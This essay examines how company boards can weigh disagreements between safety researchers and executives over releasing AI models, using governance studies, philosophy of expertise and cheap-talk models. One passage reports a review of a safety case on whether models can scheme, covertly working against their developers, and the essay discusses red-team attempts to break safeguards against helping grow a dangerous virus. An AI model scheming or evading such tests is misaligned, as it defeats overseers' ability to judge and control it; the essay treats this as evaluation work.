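# How Company Boards Can Judge Disagreements Among Experts About AI Risk

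## What a board has to decide when its experts disagree

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. It appoints and can replace the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. At companies that build advanced AI, one of those decisions is when to release a new model, the trained system that runs a chatbot or a software agent. Staff first test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Sometimes the safety researchers want to wait and the executives want to go ahead, even though both have seen the same results. If neither side gives way, the board may have to decide.

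Most directors are badly placed to judge disagreements among experts about AI risk. An excellent lawyer or banker may have no way to check whether a model can do what a researcher fears. A non-expert director is a board member who cannot directly assess the technical evidence about a model, whatever else he or she knows. It is an open question how much such a director can add by judging the advisers, how they reached their advice and what they stand to gain from it.

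### Where directors get their information

Executive directors also help run the company. They usually include the chief executive and may include others, such as the head of finance. Non-executive directors have no management job at the company and come in for meetings, and they either work elsewhere or have retired. On large American boards the chief executive is often the only executive, the result of a shift toward non-executives that *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) traces back to the 1970s. Either kind of director can be an expert or a non-expert on AI. The head of finance may know less about it than a non-executive who is a professor of machine learning.

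Non-executive directors have little time. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) report in *Board Overload* that large American companies held an average of 7.7 board meetings in 2024, slightly fewer than twenty years earlier, although regulators and investors had given boards many more subjects to oversee. They cite a practitioner study in which a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or roughly three pages a minute. A safety report on a new model would be among those pages. In a survey they also cite, 57 percent of directors had trouble picking out the key messages in their papers, and 42 percent complained that managers were not upfront enough about bad news. The 42 percent suggests that many directors distrust what they read, but it does not measure how often managers hide things, because it records only directors' opinions.

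Management supplies the board's papers and, as Gilson and Gordon point out, most of its agenda, and a part-time director has no easy way to order a deep look at anything. They name one large exception, the share price. Analysts and investors work hard to get it right, so a director can learn something from it that management did not choose to pass on. The board has no equivalent for the danger of an unreleased model, because investors have not seen the model either. The people who have seen it mostly work for the company and have a stake in the answer. The chief executive answers for revenue and the launch date. The head of safety has a stake in her team's budget and standing, in having been right about earlier warnings, and perhaps in the same company stock.

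Britain's Financial Reporting Council writes the governance code for companies listed there. Its advisory *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) makes the chief executive responsible for telling the board what senior managers think and for explaining "in a balanced way any divergence of view" before a final decision. This may work well when two other managers disagree, but when the chief executive is one of the two, the board learns of the dispute from someone involved in it. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offer a partial solution by favouring direct access for non-executive directors to certain key managers, such as the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense.

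### A dispute over three months

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is about to release a model that should refuse to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. In the first round of tests, two attempts to get this help succeeded. Engineers then strengthened the safeguards, and the company's testers made 300 new attempts, all of which failed by their count. The chief executive wants to release the model next week. The safety lead wants a three-month delay so that an outside team can attack the safeguards with methods the company's testers may not have thought of. The board has one meeting to decide.

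It sounds like one disagreement, but it contains five.

| What they disagree about | The safety lead | The chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of the test | Three of the 300 answers gave away a usable step, and the testers missed it | The testers scored all 300 correctly |
| What the test implies | The safeguards stop the company's own testers, and skilled outsiders may still get through | The safeguards work |
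| The probability of harm | About 1 in 100 that someone uses the model in a serious attack within a year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| How much proof a release needs | The company should show that the safeguards hold against outsiders | Anyone who wants a delay should show a specific danger |
| How much risk is acceptable | Even 1 in 1,000 is too much to run for three months of revenue | Every release carries some risk, and waiting also costs people who would benefit |

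### The technical part of the dispute

The disagreement over facts is the easiest to settle. Even a director who knows no biology can ask a qualified third person to rescore the disputed answers, without telling that person how each side scored them.

Experts who agree on a test score can still disagree about what it implies. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how companies test AI products, separates a measurement from the claim drawn from it and from the safety decision that follows, and warns that a valid measurement may still not fully support the broader claim. This gap appeared in a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system poses acceptable risk. The safety case was meant to show that the company's models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review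 of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the stealth tests gave moderate support at best, and only weak support to the stronger claim that a model lacked the level of stealth that would matter in deployment. The main disputes, which could arise even if every score was reported accurately, were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use.

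The gap in the invented case can be given rough numbers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses, acceptable risk and elevated risk, by dividing the probability of a test result under one by its probability under the other. This ratio is the factor by which the result should shift the odds between them. The evidential ceiling is the paper's term for the largest shift a single result could produce within a given testing budget.

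Suppose the board could live with safeguards that fail once in 10,000 attempts and worries that they really fail once in 100. If the attempts are independent of one another, 300 clean results are about 20 times likelier under the acceptable rate than under the worrying one:

(0.9999 / 0.99)³⁰⁰ ≈ 20

A director who started at even odds should now put the chance of the worrying rate at about 5 percent. If the worrying rate is instead one failure in 1,000, the same 300 results shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and that director should still put the chance at about 43 percent. The absence of failures in 300 tests is therefore good evidence against the higher failure rate but hardly any evidence against the lower one. The lower rate still matters because an attacker with an automated script can make 1,000 attempts.

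This makes two of the safety lead's complaints look more serious. If she is right that three attempts succeeded, the result instead favours a failure rate of one in 100 over the acceptable rate of one in 10,000, by a factor of about 50,000. And if the testers mostly tried variations on ten familiar tricks, the 300 attempts were not independent and may provide closer to ten attempts' worth of evidence.

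The probability of harm is even further removed from what the testers measured. To derive it from a failure rate, someone has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would persist and how much the model's help would improve their chances. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds a model to make this kind of estimate, but describes it as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, more useful than no model but unreliable where the conclusion is sensitive to its details. Cautious assumptions do not fully solve the problem, since evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf". The gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 could come entirely from such guesses, even if both people reason competently. A non-expert director cannot judge whose guesses are better but can ask which guess accounts for most of the gap, in keeping with the OECD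 advice that directors should know the possible shortcomings of complex risk models.

### How much proof, and how much risk

Even if the two sides agree on the score, what it implies and a 5 percent chance that the safeguards have the worrying failure rate, they could still disagree about whether to release. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but *Inductive Risk*, a paper in the philosophy of science, points out that evidence alone cannot establish that the uncertainty has been reduced enough. The standard for "enough" has to come from elsewhere, and a natural basis for it is how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

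If releasing a model with bad safeguards would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying one with good safeguards, release makes sense only when the chance of bad safeguards is below about 1 percent. A director who puts that chance at 5 percent should vote for the delay. If it would be only ten times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 9 percent, and the same director with the same evidence should vote to release. Directors can't learn from test logs whether the ratio is ten or a hundred.

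A scientist might reply that her job is to supply the probability and that others can decide what to do with it. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether scientists can limit themselves to that, but the answer hardly matters to a board. If scientists can, the directors have to set the standard of proof. Otherwise, a researcher's verdict of "safe enough" already includes a judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong, and directors are entitled to question it.

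Directors still need the experts here, because judging whether an outside team would learn much in three months requires a technical forecast. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats the choice of how much to test as a balance between an evaluation's burden and its effectiveness, with more demanding methods used when earlier ones are inconclusive. It describes how to weigh the information against the burden as an open challenge. The dispute over the three months is therefore only partly technical.

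How much risk to accept is the least technical of the five questions, and it is the board's to decide. The OECD principles list among a board's functions "specifying the types and degree of risk that a company is willing to accept". AI companies have mostly not written this down in usable form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and every one got less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance. The policies tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only published documents, and a company may have more precise limits in private. If it has none, whoever chooses the safeguards and the release date also decides how much risk the company accepts.

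A director's view on proof and risk can carry weight, then, without any knowledge of virology. Directors aren't necessarily wise about catastrophe, but judging these questions is their job. Much of the risk in the invented case falls on people outside the company who have no seat on the board, and the board may not have the right to accept it on their behalf. But somebody at the company will decide, and technical skill alone does not qualify the safety lead or the chief executive to do so.

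In practice the five disagreements are mixed together. Someone who thinks the risk is intolerable may say its probability is high, and someone under pressure to launch may say they are confident in the test. Directors can help separate the disagreements by asking each person what probability of serious harm would change their mind. If both people answer 1 in 1,000, they share a standard and disagree about the model. If the safety lead answers 1 in 100,000 and the chief executive answers 1 in 200, better testing may never resolve their disagreement, and the directors have to decide which standard is the company's.

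### What a board can judge

A board can try to judge four things in such a dispute. Substance is the technical question itself, such as whether a model can cause a given harm and how likely that is. Credibility is how far an expert deserves to be believed, given their competence, honesty and record. Process is how the work and the advice were produced, including who designed the tests, whether there was time to finish them, and whether people who disagreed could say so. Incentives are what each person stands to gain or lose from the decision. The last three provide indirect evidence, meaning evidence about the experts rather than the technical question.

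In the invented case, the disagreements about the virus and the safeguards are matters of substance. If the safety lead called for a delay before each of the last four releases and nothing went wrong, that bears on her credibility, though four releases without incident are weak evidence about a danger she puts at 1 in 100. If the chief executive set the launch date before the second round of tests began, that is a matter of process, and if his bonus depends on that date, that is a matter of incentives.

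On one view, judging credibility, process and incentives is enough for useful oversight. Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017) even call the directors' ignorance an advantage. In *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, published in the directors' magazine Board Agenda, they argue that managers who must explain themselves to people who know less have to spell out what they would otherwise leave implicit. A chief executive who has to explain to a retired banker why 300 attempts are enough may discover that he does not know. Similarly, the FRC guidance suggests that board papers describe how managers developed and challenged a proposal, so that directors can assess the process before the merits. There is also some evidence from company performance. According to a summary in strategy+business, a 2008 study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that outside directors do measurable good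 if they have easy access to company information.

The opposite view is that a board unable to judge substance will approve whatever is proposed by those who control its information. Gilson and Gordon describe today's directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated", even when they are talented and their boards meet every formal test of independence. One of their examples is JPMorgan Chase, which had moved to a small board of the approved kind and still lost $6.2 billion on trades that were supposed to reduce its risk. Mondaq's *How Independent Are Independent Directors?* reports a related argument by the law professors Kastiel and Nili, that directors can be independent on paper and still depend on the information management gives them. Adding an expert to the board may not solve this. Shapira and colleagues warn of authority bias, in which overloaded directors stop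 questioning a colleague who seems to know the subject.

The board itself may not be neutral. The familiar worry is that directors side with management too readily. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) notes that some chief executives complain that boards are too aggressive and mainly protect their own reputations. It mentions OpenAI's short-lived removal of its chief executive in 2023 as an extreme case of antagonism.

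The sceptics' best point is that management can filter indirect evidence as easily as technical evidence. If the chief executive's paper reports 300 failed attempts but omits the dispute over scoring, the directors see no process to criticise and no second expert whose credibility they could weigh. If the safety lead attends the meeting, the directors can hear about the dispute, but they must then judge between two informed people who contradict each other and who each have something at stake. The optimistic view holds only if indirect evidence reaches the board by a route management does not control and points to the better-founded opinion more often than chance would.

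## Philosophical arguments about whether a layperson can pick the right expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. A director who has to choose between a safety lead and a chief executive may have a harder task, because both can be real experts even when they contradict each other and at least one of them is wrong. Goldman (2001) called this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts*, and most later work starts from that paper.

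A novice here is someone who has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them for rating the experts. Scientists often rate a colleague by checking the colleague's answers against their own, which a novice cannot do. A novice also lacks the time to become an expert before the decision. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but that does not help when two people contradict each other.

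The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman replied that a director who lacks the safety lead's reasons for her conclusion may still have reasons to think that her reasons are better than the chief executive's. He listed five sources of such evidence: the arguments the two experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

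### Listening to the argument

An expert's case mixes esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, with exoteric ones, which an outsider can check too. Most of the statements that matter are esoteric. In the invented dispute over the virus, only a specialist can check whether a model's answer contains a usable step, but a director can look up whether the chief executive set the launch date before the second round of tests.

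Goldman therefore suggests watching whether each expert can answer the other's points. Suppose the safety lead rebuts every point the chief executive makes, and he never rebuts hers. The directors cannot tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but a likely explanation is that she knows more. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of expertise, and trusts speed and polish much less because a well-coached witness has both.

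Even the cautious version may be easy to exploit. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that if listeners can't follow the content, a coach can train a speaker to reply confidently to every objection without having an answer to any. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title, doubts that skill in debate should carry much weight. This worry is serious in a boardroom, where the chief executive has usually had far more practice at debate than the safety lead.

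Anderson (2011) proposes a narrower test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. People fail it if they keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils, hears a paleontologist list a series of them leading to the modern whale, and says again that there are none. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would have passed.

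The test catches people who ignore an objection but not people who answer it badly. If the safety lead shows the board three answers that she thinks gave away a usable step, and the chief executive only repeats that all 300 attempts failed, the directors can see that he has ignored her objection. If he says that a biologist looked at the three answers and found nothing usable, they need to hear from the biologist.

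### Counting the experts on each side

A director might then ask more people, but Goldman warns against simply counting their answers. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

Suppose the board asks five outside researchers whether the safeguards are adequate, and three say yes and two say no. Each researcher is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the safeguards are adequate. One independent yes then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are adequate by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and one independent no divides them by four. If a director starts at even odds and the two who say no worked independently of everyone else, the director's final odds depend on how the other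 three reached their view.

| How the three reached their yes | Odds that the safeguards are adequate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each did a separate analysis | (4 × 4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4 | 80% |
| One did an analysis and two checked it separately; each checker endorses a right conclusion 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 45 percent | (4 × 2 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 1 | 50% |
| One did an analysis and two repeated it | 4 / (4 × 4) = 1/4 | 20% |

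The vote is three to two in every row. A director who follows the majority would always side with the three, even in the last row, where their answer is the less likely one.

Goldman derives the general condition that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A slavish follower fails this condition, but so does someone who agrees with a colleague only 40 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong. An expert can meet the condition by reaching the view independently, such as through her own experiment, or by carefully checking the colleague's reasons for flaws.

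Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers (siding with the majority of experts) is often a bad idea, but argues that a qualified defence of it is possible. Goldman's warning rests on the principle that an opinion adds nothing if it is not independent. Coady argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

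A related argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey shows how an opinion that depends on someone else's might still count as evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If he first made sure that the classmate was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is reliable, and so that her answer is right, even though he did no logic himself. A biologist who defers to the safety lead after looking into her past work is in a similar position.

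Barnett nonetheless defends a version of the principle. He argues that a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first. The student who would have refused to copy from a weak classmate is not entirely predictable, so his agreement can add a little. Barnett also imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions of others who go by the strut, with each method right 90 percent of the time. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, an outsider should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with one another.

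Agreement among AI researchers may resemble the chicken case more than the guru case. Researchers at one company can think for themselves and still agree because they ran the same tests or learned the same methods, and the field is small enough that many of them have shared a teacher or an employer. Ten safety researchers who sign a memo, or ten engineers who sign the reply, may amount to only two or three independent opinions. For each extra name, a director can ask whether that person would have said the same thing if the truth were different. Coady's objection is a reason to give the extra names some weight, but not a full vote each.

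### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because a university that awards a degree vouches that the holder has mastered what its examiners accept. Anderson ranks people by scientific expertise, with laypeople at the bottom, then scientists from other fields, people trained in the field, active researchers in it, and finally its leaders. Anyone can place most people in this ranking by searching the web. The ranking works well for discounting people with no relevant training, but disputes over advanced AI often have people near the top on both sides.

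A credential can still show that someone's expertise is in the wrong subject. Guerrero notes that people sometimes present a credential in one subject as evidence of expertise in another when outsiders can't tell the two apart. The testers in the invented case may be excellent at machine learning but know little virology. A director can ask who scored the disputed answers and what that person trained in.

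Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other expert. He cites a study which found that the conclusions of cancer-drug research varied with who had funded it. In the boardroom, though, both sides have something at stake. Goldman adds that a whole research community can share a bias, for instance by exaggerating its evidence to outsiders to win funding, and that novices will have difficulty detecting this.

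Guerrero focuses on what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one person knows much more than the other, both are aware of it, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give some reason for doubt. His examples include specialist employees and their managers. He argues that listeners in these contexts are not justified in believing the expert without doing some checking first.

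He also separates four questions that are easy to run together:

- Is this person an expert at all?
- Which of the two is more of an expert?
- Does she believe that what she is saying is the truest thing she can say?
- Is this particular statement likely to be right?

A famous researcher who is obviously an expert can still be less than truthful, or be sincere but wrong. Disclosing interests helps only modestly in judging sincerity, since the board already knows that the chief executive wants to launch.

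A record of honest conduct may be more useful. Guerrero would look for past cases of cherry-picked data, misrepresented opponents, concealed results or claims to expertise in other people's fields. Many of these also appear in Anderson's criteria for honesty and for what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means that experts answer to people who can find their mistakes. A board can check some of them in its own files, such as whether the last safety report included the tests that went badly, and whether the safety lead showed her evidence to the engineers before she took it to the directors. Failing such checks is a good reason for distrust, but passing them is weaker evidence of expertise because, as Grundmann points out, non-experts can be honest and impartial too.

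Guerrero also suggests two ways to change the situation instead of judging the expert. One is to give experts a stake in being right, as when the officials who had prepared a Chinese airline for the year-2000 computer bug were in the air at midnight. This works when a failure is quick and visible, but an attack that an AI model made easier might come years later, and investigators might never connect it to the model. The other is to draw experts at random from a pool of qualified people. A board could do this so that neither the chief executive nor the safety lead picks the reviewer.

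### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some expert answers because a question that only experts can judge now (an "esoteric" question) can become one that anyone can judge later (an "exoteric" one). Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Success is most impressive when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

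Track records are a poor way to judge experts on the danger of AI models. On the yes-or-no question of whether a model will cause a catastrophe, someone who always says no will have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. Probability estimates are hardly easier to score. Suppose the safety lead and the chief executive repeated their estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, for every release. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 tests, it would take about 300 releases, each followed by a year without a serious attack, to favour the chief executive's estimate by a factor of 20. One serious attack would favour the safety lead's by a factor of 100, but the board wants to know who is right before that happens. Guerrero also says that some fields are too young to have track records, or have no accepted view of what counts as success.

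Smaller predictions can be scored sooner. Before an outside team starts work, the directors could ask both people how likely the team is to break the safeguards within two weeks, and write down the answers. After a few dozen such questions, the directors would have a record they could read without knowing any biology, much like the ones researchers have begun to collect for forecasts about AI. The record would be imperfect evidence, because someone who predicts test results well may be no better than anyone else at predicting attacks.

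An expert's track record can mislead even when it is complete and accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated communities of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The scientists can all see how well everyone has predicted so far, and they combine their own evidence with the opinions of those who have done best. These communities ended up less accurate than ones whose members relied only on their own tosses. Some scientists had lucky early records, and the others moved toward their views. Soon the opinions were so similar that the records could no longer be used to tell the good scientists from the rest.

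Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 rounds of predictions before using the records. Huang's model has limits: a coin is far simpler than a research field, and the scientists learn from one another, while a board watches from outside. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a reputation that rests on one or two early successes, especially if those successes also impressed many of the people who now agree with the researcher.

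### The case for giving up

Goldman described his own conclusion as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is gloomier. He agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right ones to consult and that people do consult them, but he argues that they can't settle the question for a novice who is really unsure whom to trust, because using them well takes expertise the novice lacks.

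Independence, for example, is hard for a novice to judge. Scientists must rely on one another because nobody can repeat all the work that their own builds on. To tell whether a group of them defers too much, a novice would need to know how much deference is normal in that field. In public arguments over climate change, contrarians accuse the mainstream of groupthink, chasing grants and manipulating the temperature record. A novice who goes through Goldman's list finds both sides making claims about each item. Levy argues that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now", because a criterion that is easy to apply tends to end the dispute early.

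Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, the philosophers' term for an expert who passes judgment in a field that is not her own. If a good economist is unreliable when she settles a dispute among virologists, someone with no expertise should not expect to do better. According to Levy, people who use credentials and similar criteria are extending trust they already have. They trust a university, so they trust its degrees and the people who hold them. People who start by trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria just as carefully and choose the wrong experts. He would rather work on institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise.

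Anderson is more optimistic, but mainly about cases in which the trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. Until they do, she thinks laypeople do best to suspend judgment. Grundmann similarly advises laypeople to trust science to select competent people through training, open competition and criticism, and then to follow the large majority of them. Neither approach helps much with an unreleased model that only a few people have tested. A board also cannot suspend judgment when it has to decide whether to launch the model next week.

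The best reply to Levy is that directors can investigate a dispute in ways that someone reading about climate change in a newspaper cannot. They can question the experts, see their files and order a new study. They can also have someone from outside the company rescore the disputed answers, ask who checked whose work, and collect predictions before the results arrive. Levy remarks that a useful criterion would already have worked. That is plausible for a public controversy that has lasted for decades, but a dispute that has just reached the board may continue only because nobody has checked yet. Levy also concedes that it sometimes helps to remind people to look at an expert's credentials or funding. Directors can carry out part of his preferred remedy too, because they can decide whether the safety lead may report to them directly and whether outsiders may examine the model.

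Directors also don't need to be sure which expert is right. The director who put the chance of bad safeguards at 5 percent had a cut-off for release of about 9 percent. If she then learns something that is only twice as likely if the safeguards are bad as if they are good, her estimate rises to about 9.5 percent and she votes against release. Levy could answer that she has to know that the evidence does point that way. If management chooses what she sees, a tidy file may be just as likely when the safeguards are bad as when they are good, and then it should not change her estimate.

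Much of the sceptical case survives this reply. Suppose the outside scorer confirms that all 300 attempts failed, and both advisers have been honest and have about equally good records, but they still differ by a factor of 100 on the probability of an attack. A director can't use anything on Goldman's list to tell whose guess is better. The warning about trespassing also stands, especially for a director with some technical background in a neighbouring field, who may be the most tempted to settle the question alone. Levy's point about existing trust may be the hardest to answer. A board that has relied on its chief executive for years is likely to accept the outside reviewer he recommends and believe it has heard an independent opinion.

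## Formal models of advice from people with something to gain

While philosophers ask how a novice can tell which expert knows more, economists who study advice usually assume that the expert knows the answer and ask what she will say, given what she wants the listener to do. A director who cannot read the test logs may still know that the chief executive wants to launch, and these models show how much that knowledge helps in judging the chief executive's advice.

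### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser learns a number and sends a message about it, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. They would prefer somewhat different actions, and both know this.

Suppose a board must decide how long to delay a new model, and the right delay is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 100 days. The safety lead knows the right delay. The board wants to choose it, but she always wants 10 days more. If the board believed her, she would say 60 when the right answer was 50. If the board expected this and subtracted 10, she would say 70, and so on until the board could learn nothing from her numbers.

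The board can still believe her if she is vaguer. Suppose she can say only "short" (under 30 days) or "long" (over 30), and the board then chooses the middle of the range she names, 15 or 65 days. If the right delay is 20 days, she wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "short". If the right delay is 50 days, she wants 60, so she truthfully says "long". The line has to be at 30 because, when the right delay is exactly 30 days, she wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65.

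Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, meaning when neither person could do better by changing strategy alone, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem. In the example, how many ranges there are depends on how much extra delay the safety lead wants.

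| Extra delay she wants | The most precise advice the board can believe |
|---|---|
| None | The exact number of days |
| 2 days | One of five ranges: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100 days |
| 10 days | One of two ranges: 0–30 or 30–100 days |
| 25 days or more | Nothing |

The ranges also get wider as the delays get longer, which is the direction in which she is tempted to exaggerate. So the board learns more from her when she recommends a short delay.

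Some of the models' assumptions fit a boardroom. Directors usually know which way each adviser leans, and they cannot check a forecast such as a 1 in 100 chance of an attack. But they rarely know how strongly an adviser leans, and the safety lead is unsure of the right answer herself. She will also advise the board again next quarter, so she has a reputation to protect, unlike an adviser who meets the board only once.

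Crawford and Sobel also assume that the listener can't commit in advance to a rule for responding. More outcomes become possible when the listener can commit, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. With no advice, the board in the example would choose 50 days and miss the right delay by 25 days on average. If the safety lead reports only "short" or "long", the average miss is 14.5 days. If the board promises to accept whatever length she picks, she adds her 10 days and the board misses by 10. If it promises to accept any length up to 90 days, the average miss falls to 9.

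A board can promise to accept the safety lead's recommendation, for instance by letting her set any delay up to a fixed limit. It has to keep that promise, because if it starts subtracting 10 days from her recommendations, she will start adding 10 days to make up for it. Full delegation is also a bad idea when the adviser is heavily biased. If she wanted a delay 30 days longer than the board would want, the board would do better to ignore her and guess.

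### Two advisers

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to this model. Both experts know the answer, and the second speaks after hearing the first. The listener always gains from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One round of advice never reveals everything the experts know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

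This supports an adversarial briefing, in which each side puts its case to the board and answers the other. It also suggests that the board learns little more when a chief executive who wants to launch brings along the heads of product and sales, who want the same. Intuitively, opposed advisers help because the board can learn from what each of them doesn't dispute. If the chief executive accepts that a delay of at least 20 days is necessary, the board can be fairly confident that it is, because he would have liked to dispute it.

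The model's least realistic assumption is that both experts know the answer. In the model, they contradict each other only for strategic reasons, so a sufficiently well-designed debate can reveal the truth. In a real dispute, a safety lead may sincerely put the risk at 1 in 100 and a chief executive at 1 in 10,000, and debate can't reveal the true figure if neither of them knows it. The assumption also makes the result about like-minded advisers too strong. The head of product may know something about the safeguards that the chief executive doesn't, and the board should consider that information even if it gives no weight to her endorsement.

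### Evidence that people can hide but not fake

The chief executive can keep an outside laboratory's test report out of the board papers, but he can't easily change its contents, so the report is not cheap talk. Milgrom and Roberts studied evidence of this kind in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*.

Suppose the laboratory grades the safeguards from 1 to 5, and the chief executive, who wants them to look good, decides whether to show a director the grade. He will show a 5. If he shows no grade, she can infer that it is 4 or lower, so he does better to show a 4 than to let her imagine something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2. He would therefore hide only a 1, and she can infer a 1 whenever he shows nothing. A sufficiently suspicious director can thus learn the grade from a single biased adviser.

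The listener has to know that the laboratory issued a grade, however. If there may have been no test, an adviser could be silent because there is no grade to report. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and well informed, and that it isn't generally enough when she is not. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one adviser must want the truth known, whatever it is.

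This is the most encouraging finding for a non-expert director because she only has to look at the good results the chief executive shows her and the bad ones the safety lead shows her. The condition fails for results that embarrass everyone, such as a flaw in a test that the safety team designed and the engineers approved. It also fails if the safety lead never sees the bad results or is afraid to show them. The director must also be able to interpret the evidence, which is easy with a grade from 1 to 5 but hard with 300 transcripts about virology.

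A board can move closer to the favourable case by asking for a complete list of the tests that staff started, including any they abandoned. Directors then know what is missing and can ask for it, but they may still not be suspicious enough. In a sales experiment, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang found that buyers made some allowance for selective reporting, but not enough (*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*).

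Most of what a board hears falls between a laboratory's certificate and cheap talk. An executive can exaggerate, but a bigger exaggeration takes more work and carries more risk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models one adviser in this position, and Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009) models two opponents at a hearing.

In Emons and Fluet's model, a plaintiff wants high damages and a defendant wants low ones, and both know the correct amount. Testifying has a fixed cost, plus a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. At most one of them testifies. If the correct amount is close to what the arbiter expected, neither does. If it is far from that, the side it favours testifies and exaggerates. The arbiter understands the incentives, so subtracts the exaggeration and reaches the correct amount.

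They compare this with a procedure in which the arbiter decides whom to hear. An arbiter who cares a great deal about avoiding errors does better with that procedure, and calls both sides if testifying is only a small burden. A board deciding about a possible catastrophe should care that much about errors, so it should summon the safety lead instead of waiting for her to object. The case for summoning her is stronger in a company than in the model, where testifying is equally burdensome for both parties. A researcher who contradicts her chief executive in front of the board may be risking her job, in which case the directors would be wrong to take her silence as a sign that the truth is close to what they expected.

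Inviting more people to speak up may not help. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when disclosing evidence has a downside for advisers, each may disclose less because others might disclose it instead, and the listener can end up worse off with more advisers. For example, five researchers who could each warn the board may all leave it to someone else. A board can avoid this by making one person responsible for reporting bad results.

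### Paying people to argue one side

The models so far assume that advisers have their evidence from the start, but in practice someone has to find it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why it can be better to give the search to two partisans than to one neutral investigator. They assume that the organisation can't observe how hard someone searched and can reward people only according to the decision that follows.

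Suppose a company asks one researcher to look for evidence of both danger and safety, and pays her a bonus if her work changes the board's plan. She finds enough evidence of danger to delay the launch. If she then looks for reassuring evidence, with a 30 percent chance of finding some that cancels out the first, her chance of the bonus falls from 100 to 70 percent, so she will stop looking. Paying her when the plan stays the same would be worse, because she could earn that bonus by doing nothing. The company can solve this problem by hiring two researchers and paying one if the launch is delayed and the other if it goes ahead, which gives each a reason to keep searching.

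The assumption about effort fits AI testing fairly well, because directors can't tell a thorough search for dangerous abilities from a lazy one if both find nothing. The assumption about rewards fits less well, since a chief executive often gains from a launch and few companies reward anyone for a delay. The chief executive also has far more staff than anyone arguing for delay. A board that relies on this argument has to appoint the second advocate itself and provide a budget, access to the model, and a career that does not depend on the launch. Even then, advocates have reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the arrangement works best when each can find what the other leaves out.

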